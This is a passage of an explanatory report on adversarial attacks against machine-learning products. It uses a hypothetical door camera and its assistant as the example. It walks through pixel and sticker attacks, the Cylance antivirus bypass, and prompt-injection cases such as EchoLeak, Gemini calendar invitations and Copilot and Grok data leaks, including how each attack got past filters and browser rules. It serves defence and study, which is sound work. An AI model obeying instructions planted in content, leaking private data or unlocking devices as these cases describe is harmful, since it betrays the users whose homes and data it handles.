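Here ∇ₓL contains the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker raises a pixel's value by ε where the slope is positive and lowers it by ε where the slope is negative. One tested network misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

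The slopes change as the picture changes, so a large step can overshoot. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The one-step attack caused an error rate of 63% to 69% for limits from 2 to 32 levels, so a limit 16 times larger made little difference. The repeated version takes many small steps of size α and recalculates the slopes each time:

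x′ ← clip(x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′)))

The attacker starts with x′ = x. After each step, "clip" brings any value that is more than ε from the original back within that limit. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent and often use it to test defences.

### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest possible detector multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average size of a weight is 0.01, changing every value by one level in the worst direction shifts the score by

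(1/255) × 150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 5.9

Suppose the detector converts a score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 3 gives a 95% probability that the picture shows a person. The attack lowers the score to −2.9 and the probability to 5%, although it changes no pixel value by more than one level.

Random noise of the same size would hardly matter, because most of its contributions cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, the typical shift is about 0.015, almost 400 times smaller than the shift from the attack. A camera can therefore work well with grainy pictures and still fail on a picture with changes that an attacker has calculated.

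Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave much like this simple detector. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that it did not hold, since the networks' response was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum above shows how small changes can add up to a large effect, but it does not fully explain why real networks fail. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on patterns that help predict the label but don't match what people see.

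### What the attacker has to know

Calculating the slopes requires the detector's weights, which a buyer can get by extracting the detector from the door camera. The buyer can then develop a pattern at home that works on every camera with the same detector.

An attacker who doesn't have the weights can estimate the slopes by querying the model with one pixel value slightly raised, then slightly lowered, and comparing the two scores. Doing this for every value would take 301,056 queries for a single step. Better methods vary many values at once, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. If the product reveals only its final answer, the attacker can start from a picture that already produces the wrong answer and gradually make it look more like the desired picture, checking that the answer stays wrong. A provider that hosts a model can limit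 suspicious queries, but the camera company can't do that for a camera in somebody's workshop.

In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example for a substitute model and then tries it on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories. The attacker needs no access to the target beforehand, but can't be sure of success.

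### Stickers and road signs

An attacker on a doorstep cannot set pixel values directly. The camera sees a pattern from different distances and angles, and in changing light. To make a pattern that survives this, the attacker simulates many views and maximises the average loss over them:

max average over t of L(f(t(x + δ), w), y)

To fool a vision system in the physical world, an attacker can optimize a pattern over many simulated views. The pattern can be bright and obvious, as long as it fits on a sticker or a piece of clothing. An early attack used printed spectacle frames to fool face recognition. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used black and white stickers to make a classifier misread road signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car system in real driving.

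Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) report the most informative test of commercial products in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 and tried to stop the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They recreated three published sticker attacks and designed the stickers using two public research models, because they did not know which AI models the cars used. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and research model, three times each.

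The car missed the stop sign every time in two of the 30 combinations and recognised the sign every time in the rest. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models in the original papers. Both successful attacks were on the same car, which still recognised altered speed limit signs.

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason in how the cars use their models. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, removed it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign. If a car remembers every sign it detects, an attacker who wants to hide one has to succeed at every moment during the approach, while someone who wants the car to see a fake sign has to succeed only once. In a simplified version of their calculation, each attempt works with probability p, independently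 of the others, and there are n moments:

hiding a sign: pⁿ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, hiding a sign succeeds 3% of the time and faking one succeeds 97% of the time. The researchers also applied their full calculation to measurements on research models. When the attacker knew the model, one attack hid the sign in 87.1% of frames on average, but its estimated success against a system with memory was 45.1%. When the attacker relied on transfer, the estimated success was 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for faking one.

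Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because the car that missed the stop signs had memory and the only car without it withstood all six attacks. The cars' models may have differed too much from the research models for the attacks to work.

The test could also make the cars look safer than they are. The team drove at 5 mph on a parking roof on sunny afternoons and did not try fake signs on the cars. The 6.67% is an average over combinations the researchers chose, so it is not the chance of fooling a random car. An attacker who owned the vulnerable car could find the two stickers that worked and use only those. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this figure counts all sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

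### The Cylance bypass

Products are easier to attack when the input reaches the model exactly as the attacker made it. In 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber examined an antivirus product from Cylance that used a model to detect malicious programs. The researchers noticed that the product favoured files from a certain video game. They copied text from the game's main program to the end of malicious programs, which then passed as harmless.

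The attacker did not have to rewrite the malware. The altered file only has to keep working. The usual limit on the size of the change does not apply, because nobody looks at the bytes of a program.

SC Media reports that the product missed all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 after this treatment. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, gives a success rate of about 85% for the malicious files tested, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. It judged that an attacker would need little effort in either case. Cylance disputed that the bypass was "universal", and TechBeacon's *When machine learning is hacked* quotes the company's explanation that the model reaches a wrong conclusion only "in limited circumstances". Even at 50%, an attacker with two different malicious programs would have a good chance of getting one through.

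According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had put some of the game's files on a list of trusted programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. If so, the weakness came partly from a human decision and not only from training. Skylight's researchers found it by analysing the engine and its model in detail, according to their post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. The car researchers had no such access, which may explain much of the difference in results.

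An attacker doesn't always need to reverse-engineer the product. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who trained their own copy of Proofpoint's email filter and used what they learned to get past the real one. As with Cylance, the altered input reached the model directly, without being affected by a camera, weather or a moving car.

### Whether it is easier to cover the sign

A good objection to the hiding attacks on road signs is that someone could put a bag over a stop sign without calculating anything, and the bag would probably have defeated all four cars. A burglar could likewise stick tape over the camera's lens.

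Criminals seem to prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples the detector marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using gradients. In another case, federal prosecutors said a man used wigs to get past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

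Covering a sign or camera has disadvantages for an attacker, though. Drivers and road crews notice a bag over a sign, and the camera company can program an alert for a dark or blocked picture. A burglar whose jacket has a pattern that fools the detector doesn't trigger that alert, because the picture stays clear. Covering also cannot make a car detect a stop sign that isn't there, or make a face recognition system accept one person as another. Blocking the input doesn't help someone sending malware either, because the file has to reach the victim.

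The company should still deal with tape first, because every burglar can afford it. A second sensor that does not use the picture, such as a motion detector, would help against both tape and jackets.

### Models that combine vision and language

Some language models also accept pictures. Suppose the company lets its assistant view snapshots from the porch. A vision component converts each snapshot into numbers, which the language model takes as input. An attacker can use the gradient methods to search for a pattern that shifts these numbers so that the assistant mistakes a burglar for a courier. Because of that mistake, the assistant may open the door even while following all its rules. A sign telling the assistant to open the door would instead be a prompt injection.

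It is unclear whether combining pictures and text makes a model harder to fool. Vassilev and colleagues cite some papers that found some resilience, and others in which attackers altered both kinds of input at once. A visitor at the door can often control both, by sending a message about a delivery and then turning up in a courier's jacket. Comparing the message with the picture would then give the assistant little protection.

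Audio and text inputs can cause similar errors. Researchers have altered recordings so that they sound almost unchanged to people, but a speech recognition model transcribes them as any text the attacker wants. Chatbots that refuse a request containing a forbidden word have answered it when the word was drawn with keyboard characters.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe this as two nested problems:

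min over w of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ, w), y) ]

For each group of pictures, the training program uses the repeated gradient method to alter them to attack the current model, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Each update changes the model, so the program has to calculate new attacks throughout training. With ten attack steps per picture, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as usual.

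Researchers compare the results by clean accuracy, the share of normal pictures that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still classifies correctly under attack. They usually test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes as the standard tool. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models from the public ranking RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in three of the tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of very small pictures in 10 and 100 categories.

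| Test and limit on the change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

On ImageNet, the attacks still defeated the model on about 21% of the pictures that it normally classified correctly. It also made more than twice as many mistakes on normal pictures as the best ordinary model. That comparison exaggerates how much the defence reduces accuracy, because the two models have different designs. The robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so better ones may be missing from it.

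A loss of this size could make the door camera's detector miss more ordinary visitors every day in exchange for protection against a rare attack. That protection might not cover the attack the company is worried about, because training against changes of four levels does not prepare a model for a jacket that changes some pixels by 200. The company would have to include patterned clothing in its adversarial training and test for it separately.

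### Adaptive attacks

Robust accuracy is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the detector sees it. A tiny change to the picture then usually has no effect, so the slopes are zero and the gradient method finds no adversarial examples. The detector may look robust even though many exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the slopes, then test the finished picture on the real system.

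According to Vassilev and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner used this kind of adaptive attack to get past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later used it to defeat 13 published defences. Later work showed that reliably detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so adding a detector does not avoid the problem.

Adversarial training has held up better than most defences. But AutoAttack runs the same set of attacks on every model, so a model that does well against it may still be vulnerable to an attack designed for a particular product.

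### Randomized smoothing

Some defences are mathematically guaranteed to work against every attack within a stated limit. Of these, randomized smoothing works best with large models. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each and uses the model's most common answer. A small change to the original picture can only slightly alter the probability of each answer, so an answer that was clearly the most common remains so.

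Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give the formula for how large a change the answer can withstand:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p_a and p_b are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 90% and 10%, R is about 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

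By this measure, a change of one level in all 150,528 values has a size of 1.52, more than twice the guaranteed limit. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each value by half its range has a size of about 43. The guarantee therefore does not cover most stickers and jackets.

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet. They used a second model to remove most of the added noise before classifying each picture, and they had trained the classifier on the cases where this removal worked worst. The system gave a correct answer with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 for 74% of pictures, at least 1.0 for 64%, and at least 3.0 for 29%. Its clean accuracy was 79% at the lower noise setting and 68% at the higher setting, which it needed for the largest radius. They tested only 100 pictures, so the 74% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

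As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains, such a guarantee means only that the prediction stays the same for every permitted change, which is no help if the prediction was wrong to begin with. The program also has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so a few certificates may be false. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes a competing method without this uncertainty, puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% but describes even that as too high for critical security uses.

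The larger practical problem is how long certification takes. Hedayatnia and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. If the door camera needs 20 milliseconds to process one copy, certifying a single picture would take 200 seconds, and the visitor might have left by then. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation and reports speed-ups of up to 494 times on small computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4. In the best case, that would reduce the 200 seconds to about 0.4, which is fast enough for a doorbell. The guarantee would still not cover a patterned jacket.

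## Instructions hidden in content that a language model reads

A burglar may be able to mislead the door camera's assistant with a few ordinary sentences in a message, without altering any pixels. This is called prompt injection. It is direct when the user of a language model writes the misleading text, and indirect when the text arrives in an email, a web page or other material that the model processes for the user, who is then the victim. Product makers mostly have to worry about the indirect kind.

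### Why the model mixes up orders and data

A language model receives the operator's instructions s, the user's request u and the outside content d as one sequence, and the probability of each possible next token t depends on all three:

p(t | s, u, d)

Developers put markers between the three texts and train the model to give the operator's instructions more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the model processes all three texts with the same arithmetic. Training can make it unlikely that a sentence in d will affect the answer as a sentence in s would, but nothing in the runtime prevents it.

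Programs that use databases can have a similar-looking flaw. Suppose the camera company's website lets residents search for past visitors by name. A careless program pastes whatever the resident types into a command in SQL, the language of many databases. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and perhaps list every customer's visitors. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap for the name and supplies the name separately. The database then only compares what the resident typed with stored names, even if the text contains SQL.

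In December 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. An engineer who relies on the comparison will expect a fix like the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from instructions, but a language model has no such separation. David C, a technical director at the centre, prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. He doubts that engineers can ever fully fix this weakness in a language model, though they can repair an ordinary confused deputy.

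This argument is based on how the models work, not on measurements, so it doesn't show how rare successful attacks can become. It also doesn't rule out a boundary outside the model, which David C recommends. He worries that companies will repeat the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases, and safer defaults spread only after a decade of breaches.

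### From a message to an unlocked door

Suppose the residents have told the assistant that couriers may leave parcels in the hall. A stranger sends a fake delivery notice that presents opening the door as a routine step. The camera company's server combines the notice with the operator's instructions, the residents' wishes and the latest alert, and sends everything to the provider's model. The alert correctly reports a person at the door, which makes the notice more plausible.

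If the model treats the stranger's sentence as a legitimate instruction, it will most likely output a tool call that names the unlock function. A tool call is a short text in a fixed format that names a function to run. The company's program recognises the format and sends the command to the lock, which opens as usual.

The attack requires an assistant that processes untrusted content, has access to something valuable, and can act or send data out. Here, the untrusted content is the message, the valuable thing is the home, and the unlock command is the way to act. Removing the unlock command would keep the door locked, but if the assistant can still answer messages, a stranger might get it to reveal when the residents are on holiday. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests and risks, Anthropic also calls prompt injection especially dangerous when a model can both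 access private data and take actions.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data. Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past each safeguard.

The attacker emailed an employee instructions for Copilot, worded like a normal business request. Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier did not flag the email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the instructions. It put the confidential data into the address of an image and included that image in its answer.

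Copilot's output filter was supposed to remove external links, but it missed one link format. The employee's program then tried to load the image automatically, so the employee didn't have to click on anything. Loading the image would have sent the data to the attacker's server, but a browser rule blocked unknown servers. The attacker got around this by using a Microsoft Teams service that the rule permitted and that fetched the address for the browser.

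Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June. It found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system, but the theft was a demonstration by researchers.

Two of the failures, the link filter and the browser rule, were in conventional software that engineers can correct. Reddy and Gujral also recommend keeping external emails apart from internal documents. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. An assistant with this restriction may miss a customer's email that the employee needs.

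### The calendar invitations

The closest published case to the door camera involves Google's Gemini assistants. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations. Gemini read the titles when the user asked about upcoming events. When the user then thanked it, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights in the user's apartment.

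The delay got around one of Google's precautions. Gemini consists of several agents, and only a central model may start them, so the calendar agent could not operate the home devices itself. But its answer to the central model included the invitation's title, which was untrusted text. The central model treated the title as an instruction and started the agent that controls the devices at the next suitable moment.

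The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, including one that streamed video of the victim through Zoom on an Android phone. An attacker needed the victim's email address and no special equipment. Some people were more exposed than others because their calendar settings let invitations appear without their approval.

Nassi and colleagues tested only their own accounts. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, but that figure depends on a scoring system they adapted, and they gave nearly all the attacks the same likelihood. The videos of working attacks are better evidence. Google called the techniques "theoretical", yet responded with user confirmations for sensitive actions, classifiers for detecting injections, and stricter handling of links. The researchers estimate that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium.

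### Copilot and Grok in 2026

Copilot remained vulnerable after Microsoft's repairs for EchoLeak. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* describes ReLeak, three flaws that Cato AI Labs found in 2026. Copilot rejected a direct instruction in an email but followed one disguised as a routine business requirement. The researchers then found three new ways to get data out.

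The first again made a Microsoft service fetch an image, although Microsoft had restricted which images the browser could load. In the second, Copilot saved a document to the company's online storage, and a background service that inspects new files visited a link in the document. The third used Copilot's tool for running code. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato found no evidence of real attacks. The patches blocked these specific ways of sending data out, but the model could still follow instructions in an email.

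Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) reports that a web page could make xAI's assistant Grok leak a user's chat history. The page contained encrypted instructions, which Grok decrypted while trying to summarise it. A filter that inspected the page beforehand would have found only meaningless characters. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), Grok was still leaking data in August, although xAI had known about the flaw since June. Adversa sells AI security products, so it benefits from attention to such flaws, but SC Media credits the news site Ars Technica with finding that the leak continued.

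### Planted documents and stored memory

Copilot found the EchoLeak email through retrieval-augmented generation, a common way to give a model information that was not in its training data. The product divides documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers. It converts the user's question the same way, picks the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's, and adds those passages to the prompt.

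A planted document works only if the product retrieves it and the model then follows it, so the chance of success for one question is

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, if retrieved)

If the product retrieves the document for 30% of questions and the model follows the instruction in it in 5% of those cases, the attack succeeds for 1.5% of questions. An attacker can raise the retrieval rate by writing about subjects that users are likely to ask about. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) similarly notes that an instruction in a calendar invitation stays in the calendar and may take effect each time the user asks about events.

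The document may also contain a false statement instead of an instruction. If the door camera's assistant consults a collection of courier companies' rules, an attacker could add a page with the false claim that a certain company always needs access to the hall, and a filter that looks for commands would not catch it. The camera company can restrict who may add documents and record where each one came from, but the assistant would then have less information about small or new courier firms.

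Many assistants also save notes about the user between conversations. An attacker can use a prompt injection to write a false note, which remains after the user deletes the original message. Nassi and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration of this in Gemini's web application. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported on CoSnitch, a chain of Copilot flaws found by the security company Varonis. CoSnitch combined malicious links with lasting changes to Copilot's memory. Microsoft has since patched the flaws.

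A false note in the door camera might record that the residents trust a particular courier, and a burglar could use it weeks later. The company can remove planted notes and documents without retraining the model, because they don't change its weights. It could also have the residents approve every new note, though the assistant would then learn their habits more slowly.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

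Developers can try to filter out planted instructions, make the model ignore them, or limit their effects. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences of the first two types in *The Attacker Moves Second*, some meant to stop prompt injections and others jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, usually against a fixed list of known attacks.

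The researchers used adaptive attacks instead. A program proposed many versions of an attack, scored how close each came to its goal, kept the best and revised them. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. On a selected set of tasks, the program succeeded in 69% of cases, and the competition's participants together succeeded in all of them.

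These percentages measure what a determined attacker can achieve. The researchers assumed ample computing power and gave some of their attack programs feedback that an outsider would not have. They also caution against comparing the defences with each other, because the tests differed. Even so, these defences failed in much the same way as many earlier defences for image classifiers.

### Training the model and marking the text

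The defences that need the least extra computation change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts of the text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside content. Both add only a few tokens and hardly affect ordinary tasks. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, known attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against these two defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step that the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request does not help against it.

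Developers can also train a model to put the operator's instructions first and the user's second, and to give no authority to instructions in outside content. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and other everyday tasks with planted attacks. The adaptive attack raised that rate to 96%. Nasr and colleagues suspect that training on a fixed collection of attacks fails for the same reason it fails in image recognition, and that developers have to generate new attacks throughout training.

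OpenAI now does something similar with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it uses to train its models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the aim is to strengthen resistance while preserving the ability to complete legitimate tasks. These goals can conflict. For example, a resident may want the assistant to follow the landlord's emailed instructions for the heating, but a model that ignores every instruction in an email would refuse. A more permissive model has to judge which instructions the resident would accept, and an attacker can try to influence that judgment.

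### Filters

An input classifier, or filter, is a second model that checks outside content before the main model acts on it. Nasr and colleagues got past three of these filters more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Their search program had access to the filters' confidence scores, which outside attackers usually lack. But many of the texts that got through looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate messages.

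Even a small rate of false alarms is a nuisance. If the household receives 20 messages a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, the residents would miss 73 genuine messages a year, and the filter might stop only one attack or none in that time. Filters that search for particular phrases are even easier to evade, because an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways.

Another kind of detector, MELON, roughly doubles the computation by running the model a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the outside content. An attack that told the model to behave well during the harmless task succeeded against MELON 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, as long as a product does not depend on them alone.

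### Confirmation and limited access

A product can ask the user before it does anything important. OpenAI tested this in simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol produced unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, in 18.8% of cases without rules about when to ask and in 8.0% with them. For GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks did not become rarer.

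These tests measured the model's own mistakes as well as its resistance to manipulation, so they aren't a direct test of prompt injection. The rules were also instructions that the model could fail to follow. The phone confirmation suggested earlier for the door camera is stronger because a conventional program enforces it. It takes residents' time and attention, though, and they may start approving requests without reading them if the requests come too often.

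NIST recommends giving agents minimal access, a principle usually called least privilege. David C describes a simple version, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes content from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger has no right to unlock the door, so the assistant would lose access to the lock whenever it handled a stranger's message.

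This would stop the attack on the door however cleverly the stranger wrote the message. It would also stop the assistant from admitting a real courier without a resident's approval, and the residents may have bought it for that purpose. The company could offer a compromise, such as a locked parcel box that the assistant may open, so that a successful injection would expose a parcel instead of the house.

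David C also advises companies to log tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers often need several attempts to refine an attack. Logging doesn't limit what the assistant can do, but the company would have to store and protect records of private messages.

### CaMeL

Some designs use software outside the model to enforce a boundary between data and control. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL, which uses two language models and a conventional program. The first model receives the user's request but none of the outside content, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second reads the outside content and extracts the values the plan needs, such as a name or a time, but cannot use any tools. The conventional program carries out the plan and, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), labels data by origin and checks each tool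 call against the developers' rules.

If a resident asks the assistant to let in a furniture delivery this afternoon, the plan might be to extract the company's name from a message, compare it with the resident's order, and unlock the door if they match. An instruction planted in the message can't add a step that sends the residents' calendar to a stranger, because the model that wrote the plan never saw the message. But the message's sender can still lie about the company's name. Because the name is labeled as coming from an unverified message, a rule could require a resident's approval before the door opens.

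*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and tool filtering, which removes tools that a task doesn't need. The loss of usefulness was comparatively modest. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke worked like CaMeL, so their results provide little evidence about it. However, CaMeL's rules and conventional program should give an adaptive attacker less to exploit than a model's judgment does.

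The loss is larger for tasks whose steps depend on the outside content. If a resident asks the assistant to do whatever the plumber's email requires, the first model can't plan the steps without reading the email. Developers also have to write rules for every tool, and rules that are too strict block useful actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make it hard to guarantee where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed FIDES, its own design based on controlling information flow.

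### Attack success rates in 2026

Developers' own figures have improved considerably since the study by Nasr and colleagues. For each test, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before acting.

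| Agent's task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts without safeguards | Scenarios without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

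In the browser test, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 without safeguards. A more capable model is not always more robust. The rate was 29.7% for Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws an optimistic conclusion from the zero in the last row. This result required auto mode, which combines a filter on incoming content with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With zero successes in 129 scenarios, the true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. In the coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models and not on Opus 5, so a fully adaptive attacker might do better. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact task, and that they risk detection if they try too often.

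OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of the indirect attacks in its internal test, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used GPT-Red, which OpenAI also trained Astra against, so Astra may do worse against unfamiliar attackers. In a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that an attacker would succeed at least once within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

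Anthropic also used a Gray Swan benchmark and reports a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. This doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra, because OpenAI used 1,810 attacks and Anthropic used 1,130, and Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's version. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes, about OpenAI's earlier figures, that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in a real product.

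### From one attempt to a hundred

A success rate of 1% per attempt may sound safe, but an attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% after 69 attempts.

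Real prompt injection attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after 10 and 99% after 100. Some scenarios are probably easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated attempts on a hard one achieve little.

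The computer test of Opus 5 is an extreme example of how much success rates can vary between scenarios. Without safeguards, about 15 of 2,800 attack attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. About 7.5% of attempts in that scenario succeeded, so the overall average would badly underestimate the risk to a product that resembled it.

A company can make repeated attempts harder by blocking a sender after several suspicious messages. But a burglar could buy the same door camera and test messages on it at home, as with the jacket patterns. A message that works at home has a much better than 1% chance of working at another house with the same assistant and similar settings.

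## Reporting and repairing a flaw in a model

Suppose a customer finds a message that makes the door camera's assistant unlock the door, and reports it to the camera company. Software companies have a well-established routine for such reports, which works for many flaws in AI products but much less well for flaws in the model's weights.

### The routine for ordinary software

The camera's firmware lacks an access check, so strangers can download clips. Once the company has confirmed the flaw, an authorised organisation gives it an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. The flaw gets a severity score, the company releases a patch, and the public record lists the affected versions.

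*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that security teams can easily miss a flaw that has no identifier. Teams tend to rely on identifiers because a typical scanner works out which version of a program a computer runs and looks up the identifiers for that version.

The usual severity score, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10. For a flaw that affects only the faulty component, version 3.1 adds two numbers and rounds up to one decimal place:

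Impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four values describe the attacker's route, the complexity of the attack, the privileges it requires and whether a user has to do something. The missing access check harms only confidentiality, but the harm is serious, and anyone can exploit the flaw over the network without an account. Its score is 3.60 + 3.89, which rounds up to 7.5.

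### Three model flaws in the same routine

The usual routine for reporting and repairing software flaws works fairly well for prompt injections in software that customers install. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists one in GitLab, a platform for managing program code, that let attackers extract the contents of a private issue. The record includes an identifier, CVE-2024-3303, and the exact ranges of affected versions. GCVE also lists a flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that let a crafted prompt bypass the step where a person approves code before it runs. Upgrading to version 0.8.5 repairs this flaw, but the language model behind the tool may still follow another crafted prompt.

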